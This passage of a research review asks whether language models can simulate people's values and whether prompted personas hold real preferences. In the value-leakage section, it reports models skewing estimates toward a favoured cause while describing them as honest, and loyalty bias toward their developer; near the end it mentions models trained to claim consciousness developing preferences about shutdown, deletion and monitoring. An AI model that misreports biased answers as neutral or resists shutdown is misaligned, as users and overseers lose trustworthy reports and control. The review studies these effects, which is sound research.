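| Name | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Invented character | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value Anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

The Value Anchor prompt gave the best fit, or tied for the best, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and setting. With the basic prompt, the answers either hardly varied or contradicted each other, which left little structure to map.

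Rozen and colleagues explain the match by what happens to the values that the prompt doesn't mention. Neighbours of the anchored value on the circle also receive high scores, and values on the far side receive low ones. Plotted around the circle, the scores roughly follow a sine wave. A simplified calculation shows why this is enough to produce the human pattern. Suppose an agent anchored at angle φ gives a value at angle θ a score of cos(θ − φ). If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation across agents between values at θ₁ and θ₂ is:

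r = cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

This gives nearly 1 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposites. The model therefore only needs to have learned which values go together, because the researchers supply the rest of the structure by choosing anchors that cover the whole circle. The result shows that a one-line prompt can produce a coherent profile, but a population in which each person has a single dominant value is unusual.

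### From values to behaviour

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, addressed both the makeup of the population and the link to behaviour. They tested seven open models, from Flan-T5-XXL to Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Their prompts named a value and then defined it. For example, the prompt for power began "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and continued with a sentence about status and control over people and resources.

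The paper cites research finding that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, so it compares several ways of mixing the prompted answers into a population. One mix gave all ten values equal weight. Another matched the human frequencies of each dominant value and used the model without a value prompt to represent the other 53%. The second gave the best match in six of the seven models, though the average score rose only from 0.79 to 0.83. Across all models and mixes, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. The paper calls these scores correlations, but each is 1 minus the distance left after fitting one map onto the other, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that agents' answers correlate with people's at 0.8.

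The models also completed five tests of behaviour. For each test, the researchers calculated how strongly each value correlated with each behaviour, then correlated this pattern with the one from published human studies.

| Test | Average match over seven models |
|---|---|
| Choices between keeping money and contributing it | 0.78 |
| Frequency of everyday behaviours | 0.73 |
| Big Five personality traits | 0.64 |
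| Choice of charitable causes | 0.45 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.39 |

Qwen3-235B did best overall, with an average of 0.68. The weakest single result was Llama-3-8B's −0.04 on helping and sharing.

These scores are correlations between correlations, so they don't detect exaggeration. If helping correlated at 0.3 with benevolence, 0 with stimulation and −0.2 with power in people, but at 0.9, 0 and −0.6 in agents, the match would be a perfect 1, even though the agents' behaviour follows their values far more closely than people's does. The tests also consist of questionnaires and hypothetical choices, so they compare what agents and people report more than what they do.

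The prompts stated the values outright, but a researcher simulating a particular person often has only that person's questionnaire answers. Yehudai and colleagues therefore replaced the description of values with a questionnaire filled in by a value-prompted model. The average match with human behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well with either, while Qwen3-235B's match fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

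An earlier approach, called value injection, trained the values into the model. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, grouped 54,763 respondents to the European Social Survey into 100 clusters with similar values and added the average profiles of 28 countries. For each of these 128 profiles, they trained a copy of LLaMA-7B to make arguments that fitted the profile and to rate arguments as someone with that profile would. On a Schwartz questionnaire, the trained models had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.189 for the same model with a prompt that listed and defined the values. The gap in error was smaller when the models predicted each group's answers to survey questions on subjects such as politics and well-being (0.099 against 0.137).

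On everyday behaviour the two were almost equal, at 0.071 and 0.073. For that test, however, Kang and colleagues assumed that a group's score for a value was also the rate at which its members would act on it, rather than using observed behaviour. They tested only groups because they had no Schwartz profiles of individuals.

### Games with human players

Games provide records of what people chose. In Port of Mars, five players in a Martian settlement divide their time between maintaining shared infrastructure and collecting points for themselves. They can also play "dirty cards", which earn points but damage the infrastructure. If the infrastructure collapses, everybody loses. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, chose this game partly because little has been written about it, so strategies for it are less likely to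 be in a model's training data.

They prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash with four worldviews that an earlier study had measured in human players. The egalitarian communitarian prompt, for instance, tells the agent to value the collective and avoid decisions that harm anyone. The table shows how often players used a dirty card when they had one and how much they spent on the infrastructure. The human players played a card-game version, so differences within a column are more informative than the absolute levels.

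| Worldview | Dirty cards, model | Dirty cards, people | Spending, model | Spending, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 15% | 14.3% | 13 | 51.4 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 13% | 14% | 17 | 52.5 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 7% | 11.5% | 34 | 51.7 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 4% | 8% | 32 | 47.5 |

The four agent groups ranked in the same order as the human groups on dirty cards, but the differences between them were larger. On spending, the communitarian agents contributed about twice as much as the individualist agents, while the human groups did not differ significantly. The rankings by points matched only in part, since hierarchical communitarians tied for second place among people but came last among the agents. The agents behaved as their descriptions suggest, even where real people with those worldviews did not.

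In another experiment, the prompt explained social value orientation and gave each player an angle from −15 degrees (competitive) to 60 degrees (altruistic). The competitive player spent three blocks of time per round on the infrastructure, and the altruistic player spent seven. Slumbers and colleagues compared these results with general research on cooperation because they had no matching angles for people who had played the game. The settlement survived in 81% of games, significantly more often than in recent studies with people. The researchers suggest that the model may be cooperative in ways the prompt can't fully override, or that its players may communicate more reliably than people do. Survival fell to 71% when they removed the group discussion.

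Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) used a closer human benchmark in *When artificial minds negotiate*. In their version of the Ultimatum Game, a proposer either splits 40 euros equally or keeps 32 and offers 8. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. They gave 17 open models one of five levels of the "dark factor" of personality, a tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense. They then compared more than 400,000 model decisions with those of 4,166 people who had taken a test of the same trait.

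As proposers, the models resembled people but responded more strongly to the trait. Their share of equal offers fell from 91% at the lowest trait level to 17% at the highest, while people's fell from 90% to 34%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, tested on a smaller scale, made only equal offers at the two lowest levels and no equal offers at the other three.

As responders, the models accepted the unfair offer 80% of the time and people 81%, but the relation between selfishness and acceptance differed between models and people. Among people, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the least to the most selfish group, so the most selfish people were the most likely to give up 8 euros to punish a greedy proposer. (The paper's introduction describes this result in reverse.) Among the models, acceptance rose from 69% at the lowest level of selfishness to 92% in the middle, then fell to 75% at the highest.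 The averages were close partly by coincidence, because the models were spread evenly over the five levels and people were not.

The researchers had also expected selfish players to accept the offer. When they strengthened the prompts by telling the most selfish responders that rejecting it was irrational, the models' behaviour became even less like people's. The prompts thus reflected a plausible but mistaken idea of selfishness, which the models followed.

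The models' explanations changed with the trait level even when their choices did not. The word "fairness" appeared in 89% of justifications at the lowest level and 9% at the highest, and the language changed for responders as well as proposers. In an earlier discussion paper of the same title, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) interpreted the patterns as "prompt-driven regularities rather than genuine motivational processes". They suggest that a persona has more influence in ambiguous situations, such as choosing an offer, than when the payoffs are explicit. The flat average hides large differences between models. Five models accepted every offer, while Qwen2.5 rejected more offers as the trait increased, as people do. The choice of model accounted for 42% of the variation in responses and the trait level for only 4%, so conclusions about the motives of "language models" as a group may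 be too broad.

### Published psychology and stereotypes

A model could produce many of these matches without representing anybody's preferences. Its training data includes descriptions of Schwartz's theory, and the prompts often use the theory's definitions, so a model that reproduces the theory's circular arrangement of values may only be repeating what has been written about it. The human patterns in the behavioural tests also came from published studies, which may have been in the training data too.

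Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models' knowledge of four common questionnaires, including Schwartz's 40-item values questionnaire. The models almost always identified which trait or value an item measured, averaging 0.94 out of 1. When asked to produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by only 0.1 points on average, while random answers would miss by about two points. A model that can identify the profile a researcher expects can therefore give answers that match it.

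This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it sounds, because anyone who understands English can see that an item about being rich concerns power or wealth, and that "very much like me" earns a high score. When given only an item's number, the models produced text that was on average no closer to the original item than a general definition of the trait was. GPT-5 did much better and also filled in 79% of missing key words, so at least some models have probably memorised the questionnaires. But the objection doesn't depend on memorised items, since a model could reproduce the circle just by knowing the theory.

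Stereotypes are a separate problem, because a model can apply one to a test it has never seen. In a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring the value-action gap*, Lakerveld (2026) tested recent open models with personas that held moderate, extreme or mixed views. A mixed persona might believe in God and support abortion rights, as many real people do. For Qwen3.6-27B, the average distance between stated values and chosen actions, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.64 without a persona. It fell to 0.38 with moderate personas but only to 0.56 with mixed ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, mixed personas widened the gap. Lakerveld had no human comparison, and people with mixed views may also act less consistently. Still, the result is a reason for caution when simulating people who don't fit a stereotype, such as a smallholder who puts nature first but has a mortgage.

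Defenders of simulation have two replies. Rozen and colleagues point out that the Value Anchor prompt mentions one value, yet the model adjusts the other 18 to fit, so it does more than follow an instruction. That is true, but knowledge of the theory would produce the same adjustments. A better reply is that the source of a prediction doesn't matter if the prediction is correct. Psychologists also learn from books, and an accurate stereotype of a group can help forecast its vote. This reply works only if someone has checked the predictions on cases where the published pattern or the stereotype could be wrong.

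### New data and individual choices

Testing a model on unpublished results rules out the chance that it has already read the answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's full record, covering personality, economic preferences and demographics, and asked it to answer as that person. These weren't value prompts, but they contained far more information than most value prompts do.

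The table compares these "digital twins" with simpler prompts. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation is calculated separately for each question and measures how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
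| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The full record improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A prompt with only demographics might predict 3 for both, while a prompt with the full record might predict 3 and 5. Both prompts are off by one point for each person, but only the full record puts the two people in the right order.

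The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to the answers of the people the twins represented. This is the opposite of the exaggeration seen in the games. A short prompt about one trait seems to make the model exaggerate that trait, while a long and varied record leaves it near its default. Using newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem.

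One pair of results points to memorisation. People tend to keep an option that someone has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a new one. This is what one would expect if the model had read about the first experiment, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Written value profiles do better when the test is close to the data they were written from. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), agents given a written account of a person's values recovered about 91% of that person's answers to the World Values Survey, and removing demographic details made almost no difference. This shows that the account preserved the information, which is easier than predicting a new choice or expressing the values in conversation, where Atif and colleagues' agents often failed. Sorensen, Mishra and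 colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found that a profile written from a person's past ratings kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. The ratings were the most informative, followed by the profile and then demographics. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also reports lower errors with descriptions of values than with demographic descriptions.

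The most suitable profiles for a direct test come from Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They collected Schwartz profiles from 959 people in the United States and used 152 of them to adapt a model's advice. For each question, their method multiplies how much the person cares about a value, relative to their own average, by how relevant it is:

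s = u × r

A resident might score 1.2 for nature, 0.4 for security and 1.5 for tradition. If the relevance of these values to a question about the marsh is 1, 0.5 and 0, multiplying each score by its relevance gives 1.2, 0.2 and 0. The prompt would mention nature and security but not tradition, the resident's highest-scoring value. Advice produced this way fitted people's profiles better than advice from a prompt containing the whole profile. However, the researchers state that they weren't trying to predict anyone's decisions, so the study doesn't show whether people would agree with the advice.

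A direct test for the marsh would measure the values of several hundred residents and ask each to rule on 20 new planning files. The authority would keep the rulings unpublished and give the same files to agents prompted with each resident's values. It would also test agents given only each resident's demographics, and agents given the profile of a different resident of the same age, income and occupation. If an agent predicts a resident's rulings no better with their own profile than with the other resident's, it is relying on something other than that person's values.

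Some files should describe situations where people may depart from the stereotype, such as a committed conservationist being offered a large sum for a field beside the marsh. Asking residents to rule on a few files twice would show how consistent they are, which limits how well any method can predict their rulings. A simple statistical model fitted to other residents' values and rulings would show how well values predict rulings. If that model also did badly, the problem would be using values to predict decisions, and a better prompt would be unlikely to help.

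## Are prompted values preferences of the model itself?

The authority can prompt one model to rule as a utilitarian and later as an ecologist. Even if each agent perfectly predicted some resident's rulings, it would still be unclear whether the model itself has preferences. To investigate this, researchers have tested whether a model's choices are orderly enough to count as preferences and looked inside the model for what produces them. They can then see what changes when a prompt assigns a different character.

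### Fitting a utility to repeated choices

*Utility Engineering* tested 23 models on pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers prompted each model to choose the outcome it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

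They converted the answers into utilities with a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome varies around an average from one occasion to the next. The probability that the language model prefers x to y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is the variance of that utility. The cumulative normal distribution function Φ gives 0.5 when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other. Software searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

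Suppose that keeping the marsh has an average utility of 1.2, building the homes has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.8 / 1), or about 0.79, so the model should choose the marsh 79% of the time. If a flood wall has an average of −0.1 and the same variance, the model should choose the homes over the wall 69% of the time and the marsh over the wall 90% of the time. If it usually chose the wall over the marsh while still preferring the marsh to the homes and the homes to the wall, its preferences would be circular, and no set of averages could reproduce them. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle.

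A good fit shows that the choices are orderly, because the formula uses only 1,000 numbers to account for choices across the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. But orderly choices aren't evidence of feeling, just as a chess program's consistent ranking of moves isn't taken as evidence that it enjoys winning.

A good fit does not establish a stable self either, because the utilities describe the model under one particular prompt. The same model prompted to play a villain might produce an equally orderly ranking that favours the opposite outcomes. Combining the two presentation orders also hides position bias, since a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes.

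### A direction that tracks preference

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for the internal source of such choices in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers assembled 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. The models repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, and the researchers used the Thurstonian method to fit a utility to each task from these choices.

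They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's activations:

predicted utility = w · x + b

The list x contains the activations at the end of the user's message, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector. They fitted it on 4,000 tasks and used another 1,000 to adjust the method. On the remaining 1,000, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen.

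The correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872 when the researchers tested the probe on topics it hadn't seen in training. This suggests that the probe wasn't just recognising topics, for instance by learning that the model likes fiction and avoids fraud. It also did better than a similar probe that used a separate text encoder, which represents the content of a task but has no part in the model's choices.

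The probe's score also changed with the prompt. When the researchers told a model that it adored or hated cheese, the changes in its scores for tasks about cheese had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in its choices. In another test, they varied one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a subject. The task about that subject had the largest score change of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. One sentence about nature might affect the ecological agent's scores in a similar way, although the biographies described interests rather than ranked values.

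One test used an evil persona, Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied an answer that fulfilled each request. The table shows Gemma's average score for the harmful requests minus its average score for the harmless ones.

| Probe | Default persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
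| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector scored harmful tasks higher than harmless ones, while the text encoder still scored them lower. The vector therefore seems to respond to the character's tastes and not only to the content of the conversation. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the answer. At the end of the request, and at both points in Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank without reversing.

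Gilg and colleagues also fitted utilities for seven personas on Gemma: the default assistant, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, Kross, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. Gemma has no separate system role, so the persona descriptions went in the user message, before the task. The results may not carry over exactly to values assigned in a system prompt.

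The probe trained on the default assistant made predictions that correlated with Kross's utilities at 0.243, even though the default's own utilities correlated with Kross's at −0.146. If the probe had learned only the default's preferences, its predictions should have been about as poor as that second figure. The 0.243 correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona showed a similar improvement over the correlation between the two personas' utilities. The personas seem to use some of the same internal mechanisms to reach different preferences.

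To test whether the vector influences choices, the researchers added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's words. Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when they reversed the direction. A random change of the same size had no effect. Across the six prompted personas, the same vector moved the average choice rate from about 5% to 95%. Qwen showed no comparable effect, so the causal evidence comes from one model.

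If one underlying agent played every persona, its preferences might show up in all of them. Gilg and colleagues looked for such shared preferences in the probes' predictions. After they controlled for the tested persona's own utilities, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona used to train the probe and at 0.29 with those of the default assistant. When they also controlled for the training persona's utilities, the predictions resembled the mathematician persona slightly more than the default assistant. They found no clear preference independent of the persona. A linear probe of task choices could still miss an agent that cared about something else, such as what happens after the conversation.

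### Preference or obedience

The Kross prompt lists his tastes, so a model that follows it will choose harmful tasks whether or not anything in the model values them. Gilg and colleagues argue that the preference vector does more than track compliance with the prompt, because steering with it made the evil persona choose harmless tasks, against its instructions. If the vector simply strengthened obedience, steering should have pushed the persona towards the harmful task, whichever task's words they altered.

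That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the vector might mark a task as the one to do next, which could override a persona without being a preference. Gilg and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't exclude every explanation based on following instructions or on how much a task stands out.

Conflicting prompts provide better evidence. In one test, the prompt said that the model loved maths and found cheese tedious, or the reverse, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify which taste should take priority, so compliance alone can't explain how the model resolved the conflict. Changes in the probe's score still correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88.

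The researchers also tested models with characters trained into their weights, which run without a persona prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all 11 trained characters better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. But when they trained a sadistic character into Qwen, transfer between the ordinary and sadistic versions almost disappeared, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. The six prompted personas ran on Gemma and the sadist on Qwen, so these results don't establish that training changes preferences more deeply than prompting does.

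The vector also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. When a prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84. Gilg and colleagues interpret the vector as a general representation of how favourably the model evaluates something. It might instead represent how well something fits the current character. A high score for sabotage under the Kross prompt would then mean that sabotage is in character, not that it is attractive. Most of the results fit either interpretation.

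### What prompted and unprompted values share

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared intrinsic expression, in which a model expresses a value without a value prompt, with prompted expression, which follows a system-prompt instruction to prioritise that value. They worked mainly with three small models (two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B) and checked their conclusions on four others.

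Han and colleagues took 26,334 opening messages from real conversations that were relevant to Schwartz's ten values. Each model answered them once with an empty system prompt and once with a value prompt. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers averaged the model's activations for the answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average for those that didn't. The result is a value vector, a direction in the model's activation space associated with expressing the value.

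To isolate what is peculiar to the intrinsic vector, they removed the part that points the same way as the prompted one:

v_unique = v_intrinsic − [(v_intrinsic · v_prompted) / (v_prompted · v_prompted)] × v_prompted

In a two-dimensional example, the intrinsic vector might be (3, 1) and the prompted vector (2, 0). The fraction is 6/4, so the formula removes (3, 0) from the intrinsic vector and leaves (0, 1). Swapping the two vectors in the formula gives the part unique to prompting.

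The two vectors overlapped, and adding either to a model's activations made the model express the value more strongly. Vectors extracted from English conversations also worked in other languages, and the relations between the vectors resembled Schwartz's circle of values. A value prompt therefore seems to work partly through the same mechanism the model uses when it expresses a value unprompted.

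The differences between intrinsic and prompted expression matter just as much to whether a prompted value is the model's own. The part unique to intrinsic expression responded to a wider range of value-related situations and made answers more varied in wording. The part unique to prompting made the model follow instructions more closely, even in translation tasks and jailbreak attempts. An ecological prompt may therefore strengthen a concern for nature that the model already expresses and also make the model more likely to follow instructions in general.

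The method probably makes some of this difference inevitable. In the prompted condition, every answer came with an instruction to prioritise the value, so an answer that didn't express it had usually failed to follow the instruction. Subtracting those answers from the ones that expressed the value therefore captures instruction-following as well as value expression. The intrinsic condition had no value instruction to follow. A fairer comparison would need prompted answers that followed their instructions equally well but expressed the value to different degrees.

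"Intrinsic" also means only that the tendency appears without a value prompt. It came from training, and calling it intrinsic doesn't settle whether it belongs to the model in any stronger sense.

### Default values beneath a neutral task

A model's defaults can influence its answers even when the user asks it to be neutral. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet depended on the answer: an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side about half the time. The researchers calculated:

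bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the frontier models, at 0.16, with 58% of its estimates favouring the good cause. In one case, an estimate below 40 million giraffe spots would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, while its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Qwen3.6, by contrast, often stated openly that it was aiming for the good cause.

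Leisure preferences also affected choices that were meant to be random. Models first rated 100 activities, then chose between pairs of them in separate conversations when a user asked for a random pick. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation was still 0.53 when the model could use a clock as a source of random digits, because it often decided what the digits meant after reading them. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

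The evidence that these biases exist is stronger than the evidence linking them to particular values. Some of the strongest bias in the betting task appeared when the only consequence was that the user and a friend might have to run 200 metres naked, so concern for the user may explain more of the bias than concern for good causes. The activity ratings also correlated closely with the models' judgements of what would be best for users. Betley and colleagues don't assume that a model pursues the same values in other settings.

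Such a bias could affect the utilitarian agent in the marsh case through its estimate of flood risk. With the invented figures, an added risk of 2 points favours the homes and 2.5 points favours the marsh. An agent with a default preference for wetlands could choose the higher figure, then apply the utilitarian rule correctly. These experiments assigned no value personas, so it is unknown how much of a default bias would survive under one. The system prompt from Anthropic's chat service often greatly reduced Claude's bias in the betting task, so prompts can at least weaken a default.

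Some defaults also depend on what the model is told about itself. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models' career advice favoured a job offer more when it came from Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more meaningful in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was considering leaving Anthropic. This looks like loyalty to its developer, but the preference might depend on whatever name the model has for itself.

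Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested this possibility with older models. They gave GPT-4o a list of positive and negative words and asked it to write "GPT" or "Gemini" beside each. When it had no information about its identity, 53% of its answers favoured GPT, close to chance. The figure rose to 94% when the system prompt said it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when the prompt said it was Gemini. Other models mostly showed the same pattern, though Gemini 2.0 Flash became roughly neutral between Gemini and GPT when told it was GPT.

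The effect also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, for which the models could have had no prior preference. Lehr and colleagues suspected that role play might explain the results, so they added instructions to be neutral and unbiased, but Gemini's preference didn't change. Training thus seems to have produced a tendency to favour whatever the model identifies as itself, while the prompt determined which model it identified as.

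### What models say and what they choose

If a model has preferences, its statements about them should help predict its choices. In Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, this often failed. They asked models to endorse a general principle, then tested it in specific situations. A preference deviation occurs when the principle that a model favours in general differs from the one that its choices favour. They measured the size of the change as:

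D = |P(principle in context) − P(principle in general)|

If a model endorses saving the greatest number in nine of ten general questions but acts on it in four of ten scenarios, D is 0.5. Over 23 sets of questions, D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these differences may not be inconsistencies. One general question asks whether people value looks over money in a partner, while the matching scenario casts the model as Peter and asks whom he likes. A model could answer that most people value money and that Peter values looks without contradicting itself. The test is more useful when both questions ask what the model itself should do.

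The answer format also affects how closely a model's stated values match those it shows in dilemmas. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values with rankings based on 3,000 dilemmas. When every question forced a choice, the two rankings from Llama-3.1-405B correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about its values. These options removed comparisons in which it had no firm view.

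When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to nearly zero or below for many models. They chose neutral answers so often that few decisions were left to build a ranking from. A forced choice can therefore produce what looks like a preference where the model would otherwise have expressed none. Fitted utilities also have this problem, since they usually come from forced choices.

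Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking of values into its system prompt. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, including in every Claude model they tested. If the ranking had described how the model already made decisions, the reminder should have helped or made no difference. Writing 16 ranked values into a prompt is evidently an unreliable way to make a model act on them, even when the ranking is the model's own.

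In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared Claude models' stated preferences with their behaviour in a less restricted setting. They asked the models what they most wanted to discuss, then let them explore a virtual building freely. Its four rooms each held a different kind of letter: the model's favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. In some conditions, the researchers attached costs or rewards to the rooms. Stated preferences correlated with behaviour, but more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. Tagliabue and Dung say that on demanding views of what a preference is, these results are not strong evidence that models have any.

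### Whose preferences are they?

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what, if anything, has the preferences in such experiments. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play, which lets people use everyday psychological language without attributing human characteristics that models lack. On this view, an ecological agent that argues for the waders is playing someone who cares about them.

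Models' answers about their roles offer some support. Lu and colleagues, who mapped the Assistant Axis, found that Llama 3.3 70B readily adopted human roles but acknowledged being a language model when asked directly. In one answer, it described itself as both a language model and an engineer. These answers are weak evidence, because steering the model away from its default persona could make it deny being a language model.

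Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that researchers use the term "role play" in many, potentially contradictory ways. It can imply an actor with its own preferences behind the character. Gilg and colleagues' search for a common influence across personas might have found such preferences, but it did not. Their results fit well with a weaker sense of the term, in which the model only produces text appropriate to a character, but they would fit almost as well if the character had preferences of its own.

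Others attribute the preferences to the character the model plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user interacts with something like a character in a story the model generates. This explains why each of Gilg and colleagues' personas had its own orderly utilities. Gilg and colleagues suggest that personas are more likely than models to be welfare subjects, beings for whom things can go well or badly, because welfare seems to require broadly consistent preferences. Their experiments didn't test consciousness or welfare.

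In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also argues that users aren't interacting with the model in the abstract. He attributes "quasi-desires" to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. If the authority replaces the utilitarian prompt with an ecological one halfway through a conversation, the character view implies that one character has replaced another, but if the conversation's memory defines the entity, the same entity may have changed its values.

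A probe trained on one persona predicts something about all the others, and a single vector steers them all. This overlap is hard to reconcile with treating the personas as wholly separate, but they can share a mechanism without sharing preferences. Two people can use similar brain circuits to value different things, and Kross and the default assistant may likewise use one mechanism to rank tasks differently.

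A more permissive view is that a pattern of choice is enough. For Chalmers, a system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that desire. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretivists define real beliefs and desires the same way, but Chalmers stipulates this definition for the "quasi" versions and leaves open whether they are real. The authority could then say that its agent quasi-desires the marsh's survival without taking a position on the agent's inner life.

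Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how systematic language models' choices are. Models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products that differed on four attributes, such as safety and effectiveness. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute a language model named as most important was the most influential one in the statistical model only 61% of the time, so the models' explanations were an imperfect guide to their choices.

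This supports a modest claim about preference. The pattern view is compatible with inaccurate explanations, since people also misjudge their own motives. Mahajan and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with it, because the pattern a researcher finds may depend on whether the model can decline to choose. The view also risks counting too much as preference, since a thermostat's behaviour is easy to interpret as a desire for 20 degrees.

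In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine internal representations and dispositions to act, and don't regard the evidence as decisive. The preference vector adds evidence of internal representations, at least in Gemma, where it predicts and changes the model's choices. The evidence on dispositions is less convincing, since a new paragraph in the prompt can reverse what the model is disposed to choose.

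That instability is the main reason to think the trained default values are more the model's own than those of a prompted role. The default is present in every conversation unless something displaces it, and in the long conversations described earlier, prompted characters often moved back towards it. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, default biases persisted even when the user asked for neutrality. The Assistant is also special on Marks and colleagues' account, because post-training refines that character in particular, while a prompt only calls up another one temporarily.

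The default persona is more durable, but that doesn't make it the real agent behind the others. It had no special influence on the probes in Gemma, and the self-preference that Lehr and colleagues measured followed whatever name the prompt supplied. Training can also replace the default. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes work in which models trained to claim consciousness also developed new preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring.

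If durability is what matters, an ecological concern that a developer trains into the weights is more plausibly the model's own than one written into a prompt. Northen and Wang's trained models kept part of their concern even under a prompt designed to remove it. But the developer chose the value in both cases, so if a prompted value isn't the model's own because somebody else assigned it, neither is the trained one.
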